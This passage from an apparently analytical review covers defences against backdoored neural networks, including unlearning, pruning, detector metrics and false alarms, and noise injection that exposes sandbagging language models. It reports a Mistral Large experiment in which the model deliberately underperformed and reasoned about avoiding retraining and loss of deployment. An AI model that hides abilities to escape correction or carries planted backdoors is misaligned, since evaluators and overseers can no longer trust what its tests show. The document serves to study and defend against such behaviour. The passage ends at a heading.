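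They compare their method with two earlier ones, confusion training and SEAM. Confusion training requires the poisoned training set and adds mislabelled clean images to it, so that the network can learn only the poisoned examples, which can then be identified. SEAM needs only the model and fine-tunes it on mislabelled images, but in the original experiments this removed the backdoor along with the normal task.

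That seems to contradict what Xie and colleagues found, and they attribute the difference to the learning rate. At $10^{-4}$, CA fell by about 50 points in their CIFAR-10 models while ASR barely changed. At $10^{-3}$, both fell to almost zero. The pattern held for 12 attacks, and also in checks on traffic signs, ImageNet and a second type of network. Training on wrong labels therefore erodes the backdoor too, but more slowly than the normal task. The defender has to stop after the normal task has decayed but before the backdoor has, and can't measure ASR without the trigger. Their practical rule is to choose a learning rate low enough that CA only falls to about 40%.

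The last column of the table suggests that wrong labels damage the network differently from clean unlearning. Random labels push the class scores towards an even split, lowering the score of any class that leads, which works against the network assigning every input to class 0. Confusion fine-tuning would then probably destroy the normal task without activating the backdoor, so the target label would stay hidden. The method of Xie and colleagues avoids this problem because it waits for the attacker to supply the trigger.

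### BaDExpert: comparing the damaged copy with the original

BaDExpert checks each input while the model is in use. The defender keeps the original model and the damaged copy, which Xie and colleagues call the backdoor expert. When an image arrives, the original model labels it, and the defender checks how confident the expert is in that label. High confidence suggests that the image contains the backdoor trigger, because the expert has lost most of the normal task but still responds to the trigger. For example, both models label a dog with the white square "airplane", but when the original labels a plain dog "dog", the expert usually doesn't.

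Since the expert is imperfect, Xie and colleagues add a third model, a copy fine-tuned on correct labels at a high learning rate, which should keep the normal task and lose much of the backdoor. If $\tilde y$ is the original model's label, the basic rule is to reject an image when

$$\frac{\text{confidence of the repaired copy in } \tilde y}{\text{confidence of the expert in } \tilde y} \le \alpha$$

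To take an invented example, suppose the repaired copy gives the stamped dog a confidence of 0.05 and the expert gives it 0.98, a ratio of about 0.05. For the plain dog, the confidences might be 0.85 and 0.10, a ratio of 8.5. If the two confidences were true likelihoods under "clean" and "triggered", then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test could catch more triggered images at the same rate of false alarms. Neural networks' confidences are not that reliable, so the version used in practice adjusts the rule, and the defender sets $\alpha$ so that the rule rejects about 1% of clean images.

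Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR from 97.2% to 5.1% and lowered CA by 0.9 points. Xie and colleagues also report the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one (guessing gives 50%). BaDExpert averaged 99.0% and never fell below 96.1%. STRIP averaged 70.2%, and SCALE-UP, the detector that brightens images, averaged 83.5%. On ImageNet, with about 6,000 clean images for 1,000 classes, BaDExpert scored close to 100%.

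The expert matters most when clean data are scarce. Against a Blended backdoor, the expert alone reached an AUROC of 96.76% and the repaired copy alone 96.35%, but with fewer than 1,000 clean images the repaired copy fell below 90% while the expert stayed near 95%. With only 100 clean images, however, the full method reached only 72.9% on this attack, worse than SCALE-UP.

Detection scores barely fell when Xie and colleagues raised the expert's learning rate to $10^{-3}$, with 99.9% on BadNets and 95.2% on Blended. But they report that at this rate the expert loses the backdoor as well as the normal task. Detection presumably relied mostly on the repaired copy by then, so these scores don't show that the extraction works when the learning rate is poorly chosen.

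They also tested attacks that tie the backdoor to the normal task. One shifts every label by one class when the trigger is present, so it should stop working once the model forgets how to recognise the classes. BaDExpert still had an AUROC of 95.5%. This is surprising if such backdoors cannot survive the forgetting, but it doesn't refute that claim. The expert keeps a good part of its accuracy, and the repaired copy can detect the shifted labels on its own, since it should still classify a dog with the trigger as a dog. The most effective attack used a trigger optimised to affect the expert as little as possible. It lowered the AUROC to 87.0%, but the trigger then worked only 73.5% of the time.

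BaDExpert does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. It would reject the same 1% of images on a clean model, so a defender who saw no attack would not learn whether the weights contained a backdoor.

### Relearning the task to find the backdoor

An exposed model can also help to locate the backdoor. Li and colleagues freeze its weights and attach a mask value to each neuron, starting at 1. They then train only the mask, on the clean samples with correct labels, to bring accuracy back:

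$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} L\big(f(x;\, m \odot \theta_b),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta_b$ are the weights of the exposed model. After 20 passes, they take the neurons whose mask has fallen below a threshold, usually between 0.4 and 0.7, to be the backdoor's neurons. Their algorithm then prunes the same neurons in the original model.

They say the procedure works because backdoor neurons have no function in the normal task, so recovery "repurposes" them and they change most. That may describe fine-tuning, where every weight is free to change, but it is an odd description of a mask that can only turn neurons down. Suppose that after unlearning, a picture of a dog scores 8 for dog and 12 for airplane, with the whole 12 coming from one neuron. Lowering that neuron's mask to 0.3 reduces the airplane score to 3.6, and the network answers "dog" again. The mask restores the right answer by weakening the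 neuron, without giving it a new function.

If this reading is correct, the mask's ability to restore accuracy means that clean unlearning left much of the normal task in place, hidden by a stronger signal. Lin and colleagues reached a similar view from their activation measurements.

The removal results support the idea that clean unlearning makes the backdoor's neurons easier to identify. Li and colleagues tested mask-and-prune and plain fine-tuning on correct labels, each with and without clean unlearning first. The figures are averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

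| Preparation | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after mask and pruning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.29% | 7.53% |
| Random wrong labels | 33.46% | 2.80% |
| Clean unlearning | 6.88% | 1.37% |

CA stayed above 91% in the right-hand column and at 89.69% or more in the other. In the fine-tuning column, random labels hardly helped on average, though they should have helped about as much as unlearning if damage alone were enough to make a backdoor removable. A possible explanation is that clean unlearning activates the backdoor's neurons, as adversarial noise seems to in BAN, while random labels do not. The results for individual attacks are less consistent. Random labels helped a great deal against the Blended backdoor (43.81% down to 8.80%) and made things worse against the Nash attack (30.67% up to 56.82%), so this explanation is a guess that fits the averages. Li and colleagues write that the mechanism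 needs further study.

RNP did less well when Min and colleagues, who developed a competing method, ran its published code against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate fell from 98.18% to 6.60%, but clean accuracy also fell by an average of 9.61 points, and by 29.47 points for one attack. This loss of accuracy suggests that RNP pruned many useful neurons because its mask had not cleanly separated the two tasks. The pruning threshold may also be to blame, since it determines how many neurons are removed.

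### Reading the signal from the last layer

Min and colleagues' method, unlearn-and-relearn (ULRL), flags neurons by how far their weights move during the unlearning itself, without using a mask. It records the weights of the last layer, raises the loss on the clean samples until accuracy on them is below 20%, and flags any neuron whose weights have moved abnormally far compared with the median. This measure is close to the neuron weight change of Lin and colleagues, but restricted to one layer.

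That layer has one neuron per class, so the ten "neurons" of the CIFAR-10 network are its ten class outputs. In the worked example, a Blended backdoor with target class 0, the outputs for class 0 and class 6 (frogs) scored 23.20 and 12.43, both above the threshold of 3.5. The method ranked the true target label first without the trigger.

It had also flagged frogs, which have no special role in this attack. The reason may be simple. The gradient for the weights $w_j$ of class $j$ is

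$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (p_j - y_j)\,\phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ are the features that enter the last layer. A class output therefore moves far when many images of other classes give it a high probability. In other words, the weight change measures much the same thing as counting where the wrong predictions go, and frogs may have been the second most popular wrong answer. A clean network would have popular wrong answers too. Min and colleagues interpret the movement of the frog output as involvement in the backdoor, but the example includes no clean network to compare it with.

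To remove the backdoor, they restore the original weights, replace those of the two flagged outputs with random values (1,026 numbers in all) and fine-tune the whole network on correct labels. An extra term in the loss pushes the flagged outputs' weights away from their old direction:

$$L + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \frac{w_i \cdot w_i^{\text{old}}}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_i^{\text{old}}\|}$$

where $S$ is the set of flagged outputs and $\alpha$ sets how hard the term pushes. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the new and old weights, so it is lowest when they point in opposite directions. In the example, ASR fell from 99.92% to 0.49% within eight passes, with CA at 90.43%.

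ULRL reduced the average attack success rate to 1.23% across 12 attacks on the same kind of network. On a different architecture, VGG19, the average was 12.66%, and the worst attack still succeeded 36.93% of the time. With 50 or 100 clean images instead of 500, ULRL no longer worked adequately against several of the subtler triggers. Min and colleagues suspect that unlearning on so few images fails to identify the right outputs.

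Changing two rows of weights in the last layer can break the link between the label "airplane" and whatever detects the trigger in earlier layers, but it can't delete that detector. Breaking the link seems to be enough to disable the attack. The success of ULRL is therefore evidence that unlearning often finds the target label, but little evidence of where the network recognises the trigger.

### Text classifiers

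Li and colleagues repeated their experiments on BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, fine-tuned to sort film reviews by sentiment, tweets by whether they are abusive, and news articles by topic. For four attacks that used inserted words or sentences as triggers, a few passes of clean unlearning on the two review datasets greatly reduced clean accuracy but left the attack success rate largely unchanged. So exposure can work on text, at least when the payload is a fixed label.

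Removal worked less well than on images. The table shows the average over six attacks, with the mask applied to BERT's normalisation layers.

| Dataset | Classes | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after unlearning, mask and pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short reviews) | 2 | 43.12% | 24.09% |
| IMDB (long reviews) | 2 | 23.12% | 21.93% |
| Twitter | 2 | 33.75% | 16.98% |
| AG's News | 4 | 22.94% | 18.67% |

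These rates overstate the strength of the remaining backdoors. With only two classes, every mistake on a review outside the target class counts as a successful attack, so a model with 89% accuracy and no backdoor would have an ASR of around 11%. For AG's News, where mistakes can be spread over three wrong topics, the ASR without a backdoor would be nearer 3%, well below 18.67%. The gain from unlearning on IMDB is also only slightly more than one percentage point.

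Two-class tasks also complicate the unlearning. In sentiment classification, a model can raise its loss by swapping the positive and negative labels. It then gets every review wrong but still separates positive reviews from negative ones. Chance accuracy is 50% here, so a defender who continues until accuracy falls to 10%, as on CIFAR-10, would produce an inverted classifier that still uses all the features of the normal task. Stopping near 50% is better, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a model that guesses from one that always predicts the same label.

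### What is the normal task of a general-purpose model?

The normal task of each of these classifiers is easy to state, and 500 samples from the training distribution represent it. The normal task of an assistant that translates, writes code, summarises contracts and answers medical questions can't be described so briefly. The defender has to choose the samples for clean unlearning, and that choice determines which ability it removes.

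Suppose the assistant has 2,000 distinguishable skills and the clean samples cover 20 of them. If unlearning removed exactly those 20, the surviving behaviour would include 1,980 legitimate skills and perhaps one backdoor, so survival would no longer indicate that a behaviour was planted. BaDExpert would have a similar problem. If the samples contained no contracts, the damaged copy and the original would agree on every contract, and the expert would treat them all as triggered.

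However, the damage spreads beyond the fine-tuning samples. Xie and colleagues could partly separate clean accuracy from attack success rate with a single mislabelled image, which can represent only one class of ten. Their ImageNet experiments used about six images per class. Classes in an image network share most of their features, so harming one harms the others. Language skills similarly share grammar and vocabulary, so raising the loss on any English text might well impair all of them.

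But broader unlearning may also damage a hidden behaviour that requires skill, such as writing code with a security hole. The defender of a general-purpose model therefore risks either using samples so narrow that most normal behaviour survives or unlearning so much that the model can no longer carry out the hidden behaviour.

Wrong labels might be the more promising tool here. The closest equivalent of shifting every label by one would be to pair each prompt with the answer to a different prompt and fine-tune gently on these pairs. The model would have to stay fluent to fit them, but it would lose the connection between question and answer. A planted reply that depends on little more than a trigger phrase could plausibly survive this, unlike one that depends on understanding the question. Any skill missing from the prompts would still need checking separately.

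## How exposure is measured and what it adds to detection

Pruning, weight perturbation, training on wrong labels and clean unlearning can all leave a network that fails at its normal task but still gives the target label when the trigger is present. To compare these methods, Li and colleagues combined clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) into one score, the Backdoor Exposure Metric (BEM). They then ran two existing detectors, STRIP and Neural Cleanse, on the exposed models, and both worked much better than on the original models. These results are hard to interpret, because a network that gives every image the same label can also get a high score.

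### The exposure metric

The experimenter runs an exposure method for $t$ passes through the data, measures both rates after each pass, and calculates

$$\mathrm{BEM} = \frac{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\left(\mathrm{ASR}_i-\mathrm{CA}_i\right)}{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\mathrm{ASR}_i} = 1-\frac{\overline{\mathrm{CA}}}{\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}}$$

where a bar means the average over the passes. The form on the right follows by simple algebra, and it shows that the score depends only on the ratio of the two rates. With an ASR of 0.98 and a CA of 0.08, BEM is 0.92. With an ASR of 0.20 and a CA of 0.02, it is 0.90, although the trigger now fails four times out of five. Li and colleagues describe the metric as relative to the original ASR, but their formula divides by the ASR of the exposed models. Dividing by an original ASR of 0.98 would give 0.92 and 0.18, which separates the two cases clearly.

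An unaltered backdoored model scores about 0.07 because its CA and ASR are both above 90%. A ten-class model that always responds to the trigger and classifies clean images at chance scores 0.90, and any higher score requires a CA below chance.

BEM depends on ASR, which only someone with the trigger can measure, so it is useful for comparing methods in a laboratory but not for inspecting an unknown model. One of the compared methods also relied on the trigger. Li and colleagues chose how much to prune by looking for an ASR of at least 90% with a CA of almost 30%, which a defender without the trigger could not have done.

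### Four methods against ten attacks

Li and colleagues tested the methods on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and gave the defender 500 clean samples. The table lists the BEM for each attack.

| Attack | Pruning | Random wrong labels | Adversarial weight perturbation | Clean unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnePixel | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| BadNets | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
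| Trojan | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Blended | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| SIG | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Adv (clean-label) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Smooth | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Nash | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Dynamic (input-aware) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| WaNet | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Clean unlearning has the best average and never falls below 0.86. Weight perturbation beats it on four attacks and trails it most on Adv and Blended. Excluding those two attacks, both methods average 0.94. Li and colleagues think perturbing the weights can interfere with the backdoor's features. The wrong-label method does worst on the Dynamic and Trojan attacks.

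Pruning scores between 0.60 and 0.68 on everything, probably because of where they stopped pruning. A CA of 30% with an ASR of 90% gives a BEM of 0.67 whatever the attack. They ran clean unlearning until CA fell below 10%, so the methods weren't compared at the same level of damage. The table also gives only one score for each combination, with no measure of spread. Xu and colleagues found that searches for adversarial noise vary a lot between runs, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

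A high BEM also doesn't guarantee that the method has isolated the backdoor. Li and colleagues conclude from plots of the networks' features that weight perturbation had difficulty separating the Nash backdoor from the normal features, yet its BEM on Nash is 1.00. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that too much unlearning makes the exposed model less useful. When unlearning ran for 15 passes instead of 10, the later pruning step removed no more of the backdoor and reduced accuracy far more for four of five attacks. BEM could well stay high after too much unlearning, because it doesn't penalise a CA near zero or the loss of other information in the network.

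The attacks in the table are also fairly heavy, with 8% to 10% of the training images poisoned. Li, Lyu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with BadNets, using the unlearned model to find and prune the backdoor's neurons. After pruning, CA was 92.22% with 5,000 poisoned images, 84.80% with 500 and only 56.32% with 250. They suspect that backdoor neurons are harder to tell apart from normal ones when fewer images are poisoned. If so, the scores in the table are probably too optimistic for an attacker who poisons one image in a thousand.

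### When every picture is an airplane

If airplanes are the target class, a collapsed network that labels every picture "airplane" has an ASR of 100% and a CA of 10%. Its BEM is therefore 0.90, even though the square doesn't change any picture's label.

A network can have a high BEM without a backdoor. For example, a clean network may collapse into labelling every image as class 3, cats. If "cat" is the target label, its ASR on pictures of the other nine classes with a white square painted on them is 100%. BEM is again 0.90, higher than the averages for pruning, wrong labels and weight perturbation in the table.

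If exposed models gave the target label for every input, as Li and colleagues claim, ASR would contain no information about the trigger.

Scores of 0.99 and 1.00 don't solve the problem. If the clean test set includes airplanes, the network must mislabel those too to reach such scores, and unlearning encourages this. The network can raise its loss on a picture of a dog by raising the airplane score, but it has to lower that score on a picture of an airplane. A network that calls airplanes "ship" and everything else "airplane" has a CA of 0%, an ASR of 100% and a BEM of 1.00, even if it ignores the square.

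A better test compares the same pictures with and without the trigger. Let $r$ be the share of clean images from the other nine classes that the exposed model already assigns to the target class. The trigger's own contribution is then $\mathrm{ASR}-r$. Two invented models have the same BEM but very different contributions:

| Exposed model | CA | ASR | BEM | $r$ | ASR − $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
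| A | 8% | 98% | 0.92 | 12% | 86 points |
| B | 8% | 98% | 0.92 | 96% | 2 points |

The response to the trigger has survived in model A, but model B's ASR doesn't show whether it has survived there too. The experimenter could check by comparing class scores instead of labels. If the square raises the airplane score in model B by as much as it did in the original network, the response is intact even though the label can't change further.

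### STRIP on an exposed model

The STRIP results are the best evidence in Li and colleagues' study that exposed models still respond to the trigger. STRIP blends an incoming image with others and flags it if the model's predictions stay unusually certain. Li and colleagues ran the same procedure on the exposed model instead of the original. They measured success by AUROC, where 100% means that every triggered image ranks above every clean one, 50% is chance, and a value below 50% means that clean images tend to rank above triggered ones.

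| Model given to STRIP | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.91% | 28.65% (SIG) | 97.82% (Adv) |
| After pruning | 70.49% | 50.34% (SIG) | 87.06% (BadNets) |
| After wrong labels | 87.92% | 76.14% (Nash) | 99.17% (BadNets) |
| After weight perturbation | 89.59% | 78.62% (WaNet) | 99.99% (Adv) |
| After clean unlearning | 90.94% | 81.29% (SIG) | 98.16% (BadNets) |

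If a network gave identical outputs for all images, STRIP could not tell triggered images from clean ones, and its AUROC would be 50%. After clean unlearning, STRIP's AUROC was above 81% on every attack, so the networks must still have responded differently to triggered images, which is evidence against a complete collapse.

AUROC does not measure the size of the difference, because it depends only on how the images are ranked. If the model's predictions were only slightly more confident for every triggered image than for every clean one, AUROC would still be 100%. Li, Lyu and colleagues found that unlearning widened the average difference in entropy between clean and triggered images to nearly 0.2.

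Li and colleagues also contradict themselves about which images to flag, choosing those with low entropy in one passage, as the original STRIP does, and those with high entropy in another. Either direction could be right for a damaged network, since a collapsed one may be very certain about clean images too. A defender needs to know the direction beforehand, because using the wrong one turns an AUROC of 91% into 9%.

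Exposure can also make STRIP worse. On the Adv attack, STRIP scored 97.82% with the original model, 92.93% after clean unlearning and 68.84% after pruning. Li and colleagues suggest that a pruned network becomes more stable on blended clean images, so these start to look like triggered ones. For the Trojan attack, they report an improvement to 99.99% in their text but list 95.12% in their tables. The text is probably wrong, because the tables' average of 90.94% is correct only with the lower figure.

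BEM poorly predicts how much STRIP improves. Wrong labels have a much lower average BEM than weight perturbation (0.76 against 0.88) but almost the same AUROC, and they beat clean unlearning on four of the ten attacks. The gain also depends on the choice of attacks. Xie and colleagues tested STRIP without any exposure on a different set of twelve attacks and measured 70.2%.

### Neural Cleanse on an exposed model

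Neural Cleanse flags a model if one class has an abnormally small trigger. Li and colleagues report that its detection rates on the ten attacks, in the order of the first table, are 60, 90, 80, 80, 40, 70, 10, 10, 40 and 40%. After clean unlearning, the rate is 100% on all ten.

The reported average for Neural Cleanse alone is 68%, but the ten figures average 52%. This discrepancy affects whether the weaker exposure methods seem to improve detection. After exposure by pruning, for example, the average was below 70%, which could be a clear improvement on 52% but hardly one on 68%.

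Li, Lyu and colleagues had reported a similar experiment a year earlier, in which the task was to identify the target label. Across ten attacks, Neural Cleanse identified it correctly 63.5% of the time on the original models and 98.5% of the time on the unlearned ones. The class that the unlearned model predicted most often was the target label every time, so Neural Cleanse's search for a trigger was not needed to find the label.

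In both papers, every attack had class 0, "airplane", as its target. The perfect score over ten attacks would be much stronger evidence if the targets had varied, because a procedure that always answered "airplane" would also be right every time. If unlearning tends to drive this type of network towards airplanes for some unrelated reason, all ten results would be correct by accident. The benign model that Wu and Wang perturbed drifted towards cats, which is slight evidence against this, but unlearning might favour a different class than perturbation does. Planting the same backdoors with other target labels would easily settle the question.

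The trigger search can also give a false alarm on a collapsed network, because an empty patch is enough to send pictures into the favoured class. In the earlier example with invented trigger sizes, nine classes had sizes between 80 and 110, and class 0 (airplanes) had a size of 15. If the size for class 0 drops to 0, the median stays at 93.5 and the scaled distance at 11.1, so the anomaly index for airplanes is 93.5/11.1, or 8.4. This is far above the threshold of 2 and higher than the index of 7 for the real backdoor in that example. A clean network that had collapsed into predicting cats would produce the same alarm for cats.

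The recovered triggers suggest that the exposed networks in these experiments had not collapsed to giving one answer for every input. If they had, nothing would steer the search toward any pattern. In Li and colleagues' examples, which cover several attacks, the patterns recovered from the exposed networks look closer to the real triggers than those recovered from the original networks. But testing the recovered patterns on the original networks would give stronger evidence than a few pictures.

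### False alarms on clean models

The most important control is to run the whole procedure on models without a backdoor. Neither of the two papers on clean unlearning reports doing so. Li and colleagues say they also use AUROC for model detection, but calculating it would require clean models to rank against the backdoored ones. Their detection rule also seems unable to classify any model as clean. It takes the class that the exposed model predicts most often as the backdoor label, then treats the existence of such a label as a sign of a backdoor. Every classifier has a most common prediction, so the rule needs a threshold, and setting it requires clean models.

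The same question arises for pruning. In *Quarantine*, Chen and colleagues draw on earlier findings about sparse networks to argue that the Trojan score should be about zero when nobody has attacked the network. In their opening example, the score peaks after pruning has removed more than 99.97% of the weights. A network with so few weights left could easily label every picture the same way, with or without a backdoor.

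As controls, Xu and colleagues trained 20 clean models of each of three network types and counted how many each detector flagged. Two of the detectors, FeatureRE and UNICORN, look for triggers in a network's internal features as well as, or instead of, the input pixels.

| Detector | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
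| UNICORN | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF with penalty | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| BAN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Detection rates can be misleading without false-positive rates. UNICORN caught all 20 ResNet-18 models with a WaNet backdoor, while Neural Cleanse caught 11, but UNICORN also flagged a third of the clean models. The improved BTI-DBF flagged no clean ResNet-18 models but 6 of the 20 clean VGG16 models, so the false-positive rate on one type of network is a poor guide to the rate on another.

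False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, and that a detector catches all 10 but also flags 15% of the clean models, as BTI-DBF did here. The defender gets about 160 alarms, of which about 150 are false.

BAN is itself a form of exposure and does well in this test, so exposure can work without many false alarms, at least on CIFAR-10. Clean unlearning does a different kind of damage, and whether it also produces few false alarms depends on how strongly clean networks collapse when they unlearn their task.

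### Comparing classes within one model

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) applies a related idea to one class at a time. Many detectors calculate a score for each class and report a backdoor if one class stands out. Each class's score comes from its own features, such as wings for airplanes, and the target class's score also comes from the trigger. If some of the other classes have very distinctive features, the target class may not stand out.

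Suppose airplanes score 10, with 6 points from the trigger and 4 from ordinary airplane features, while cats score 9 and ships 8. No class is an obvious outlier. Suppressing each class's ordinary features until they contribute only 1 point leaves airplanes at 7 and cats and ships at 1. In a clean network, airplanes would also fall to about 1.

Yang and colleagues do this with a small set of clean examples from each class. While the detector searches for the highest score, a constraint keeps the search orthogonal to the features those examples share. They say the method can be added to many existing detectors. They also test it on a new attack that mixes correctly and incorrectly labelled poisoned images to make detection harder.

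Unlike the exposure methods, this approach has a built-in comparison. It suppresses all the classes in the same way, so the other nine show how far a class without a backdoor should fall. The comparison would be less useful if the trigger resembled the target class's own features, because the constraint would then suppress both.

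## Weight noise and language models that hide abilities

A language model can hide an ability by deliberately performing badly on a test, whereas a backdoored classifier hides a planted behaviour while doing its normal task well. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, whether the model does it by itself or its developer arranges it. Companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, before deciding what safeguards a model needs. A model that sandbagged on these tests would look safer than it is.

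To expose an ability that a language model hides, a method has to weaken the underperformance without removing the ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried to do this by adding random noise to the weights. Noise should almost never make a model much better at a test if the model isn't hiding an ability. So if the noised model does much better than the original, something in the original was probably holding the ability back.

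### Which breaks first

To fail a multiple-choice question on purpose, a model has to find the right answer, keep to the aim of failing and choose a different option. An honest answer requires only the first step. Noise that disrupts the other two may therefore leave the model answering correctly.

A backdoor is independent of the normal task and is often a simple rule with one fixed output. In sandbagging, the hidden part is the ability, which is more complex than the underperformance. The underperformance may also depend on the ability, since a model can score far below chance only if it can find the right answers and avoid them. Using weight noise to reveal the ability therefore relies on the underperformance being more fragile. The noise is not targeted at the underperformance, whereas adversarial methods search for weight changes that raise a classifier's loss.

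Suppose that, after some amount of noise, the ability still works on a share $A$ of the questions and the underperformance on a share $S$, independently of each other. Let $a$ be the model's honest score, $l$ its sandbagging score and $g$ the score from guessing. If the model guesses wherever the ability is gone, then

$$\text{score} = A\,\big[S\,l + (1-S)\,a\big] + (1-A)\,g$$

The table uses invented values of 80% for $a$, 10% for $l$ and 25% for $g$, as on a test with four options.

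| Effect of the noise | $A$ | $S$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Underperformance breaks first | 0.8 | 0.2 | 58% |
| Ability breaks first | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Both destroyed | 0 | 0 | 25% |

A score of 58% reveals the hidden ability, because the model can't plausibly reach it by guessing. Guessing could explain a score of 25%, so that score doesn't show whether the model has the ability, even though it is two and a half times the original score.

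### The noise sweep and the improvement ratio

The procedure of Tice and colleagues has four steps:

1. Test the model without noise to get its baseline score $b$.
2. Add to every weight its own random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, then repeat the test.
3. Raise $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with fresh noise each time.
4. Repeat the whole sweep five times and take the best score $m$ that any noised model reached.

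The improvement ratio is

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

Five sweeps of 100 noise levels give 500 noised models. At the highest noise level, about 95% of the weights change by less than 0.02. The researchers stopped there because models became incoherent with more noise. The tester has to be able to alter the weights but doesn't need to read them, so a company could in principle run the procedure for a regulator without handing over the model.

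For some experiments they used a faster version that adds noise to the weights of the model's linear layers through the product of two thin matrices. Their formula for matching the two kinds of noise depends partly on an assumed scaling, but the two versions gave overlapping results on the one model where they compared them.

### Three ways to make a model underperform

In most of their experiments, Tice and colleagues prompted the model to fail. They instructed Llama and Mistral models to get about three quarters of the answers wrong. They instructed Phi-3 models to answer incorrectly and claimed that the future of humanity depended on it. They also tested password-locked models, which are trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The honest version of a password-locked model is the same model with the password in its prompt.

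The third setting contains no instruction to underperform. The prompt asks Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, to do its best on a maths test. While opening the test files, the model finds a note in which a developer writes that a score above 5% will stop its deployment and lead to training that removes its knowledge of arithmetic. In the control version, the developer writes that a score below 95% will stop its deployment.

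| Setting | Model | Test | Honest ratio | Sandbagging ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Mistral-7B | AI2 (school science) | 1.067 | 2.442 |
| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Prompt | Phi-3-medium | AI2 | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Password | DeepSeek-7B | GSM8K (maths problems) | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Password | Mistral-7B | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Note only | Mistral Large | GSM8K, 30 questions | 1.075 | 1.515 |

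The sandbagging ratio was higher than the honest one in every combination of model and test, though sometimes only slightly. Among the prompted models, Phi-3-medium and Llama-3-8B were the extremes. DeepSeek's ratio of 5.0 has a standard error of 1.7, so its size is uncertain.

The honest and sandbagging prompts differed in length, which might have affected the results. To check this, Tice and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a short prompt telling it to answer at most $x$% of questions correctly, and varied only the number. The model's best score was about 75%. For every cap below 70, noise improved the score by more than 10%. Because the prompts were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the noise weakens the instruction itself.

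The Mistral Large experiment is closest to what evaluators worry about. The note lowered accuracy from roughly 93% to 66.6%, but two of the noised models then answered all 30 questions correctly. In its reasoning before wrong answers, the original model wrote about staying under the threshold to protect its deployment. The two noised models with perfect scores didn't mention the note. However, the underperformance was sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When the researchers deleted a phrase about monitoring, the model returned to its full performance without any noise.

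Tice and colleagues also trained a small decision-tree classifier to label a model as honest or sandbagging from the improvement ratio alone. It was right 96.2% of the time on average on models left out of its training, compared with 86.7% for a linear classifier. Half of the measurements came from sandbagging models, so guessing would score 50%. They conclude that the rise is distinctive enough to identify sandbagging without an honest version of the model for comparison.

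### How the ratio inflates

The improvement ratio has two weaknesses. It divides by a number that may be close to zero, and its numerator is the best of many attempts. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A model that guesses gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The best of 500 independent guessers will get roughly 38 right, about three standard deviations above the average. The table shows how this affects the ratio for four invented models.

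| Model | Baseline | Best noised score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and able | 80% | 83% | 1.04 |
| Honest, guesses on this test | 25% | 38% | 1.5 |
| Told to fail, guesses under noise | 7% | 38% | 5.4 |
| Told to fail, ability recovered | 7% | 72% | 10.3 |

The second model hides nothing, yet its ratio is higher than many in the experiments with sandbagging prompts. The third has a ratio of 5.4 but shows no ability under noise. On a test with open answers, a model that hides nothing might solve one problem in 100 before noise is added and, by chance, three in its best noised version, for a ratio of 3. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined. Tests of dangerous abilities are often very hard, so low baselines will be common in the cases where evaluators would want the method.

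The honest models in the experiments did not show this inflation, and none had a ratio above 1.15. They mostly did well on the tests, and weak noise leaves most of a good model's answers unchanged, so its noised versions are far from 500 independent attempts.

Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.286 implies a baseline below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. A rise from 7% to 72% would give this ratio and would be a real recovery. But a 7% baseline on four-option questions is suspicious even without added noise, because a model without the ability would score about 25% by guessing.

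The perfect Mistral Large scores are unlikely to be due to luck. If the model's underlying accuracy was two thirds, the chance of 30 right answers in a row is at most $(2/3)^{30}$, or about 5 in a million. Even over 500 attempts, the chance of at least one perfect score would be less than 0.3%. The test was small and the researchers ran it only once, but the recovery looks genuine.

A tester can remove most of the inflation by retesting the best noised model on new questions. A model that scored well by luck would fall back to about 25%, while one that had recovered an ability would keep most of its gain. Reporting the gain in points above chance would also be clearer than reporting a ratio.

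### The auditing game

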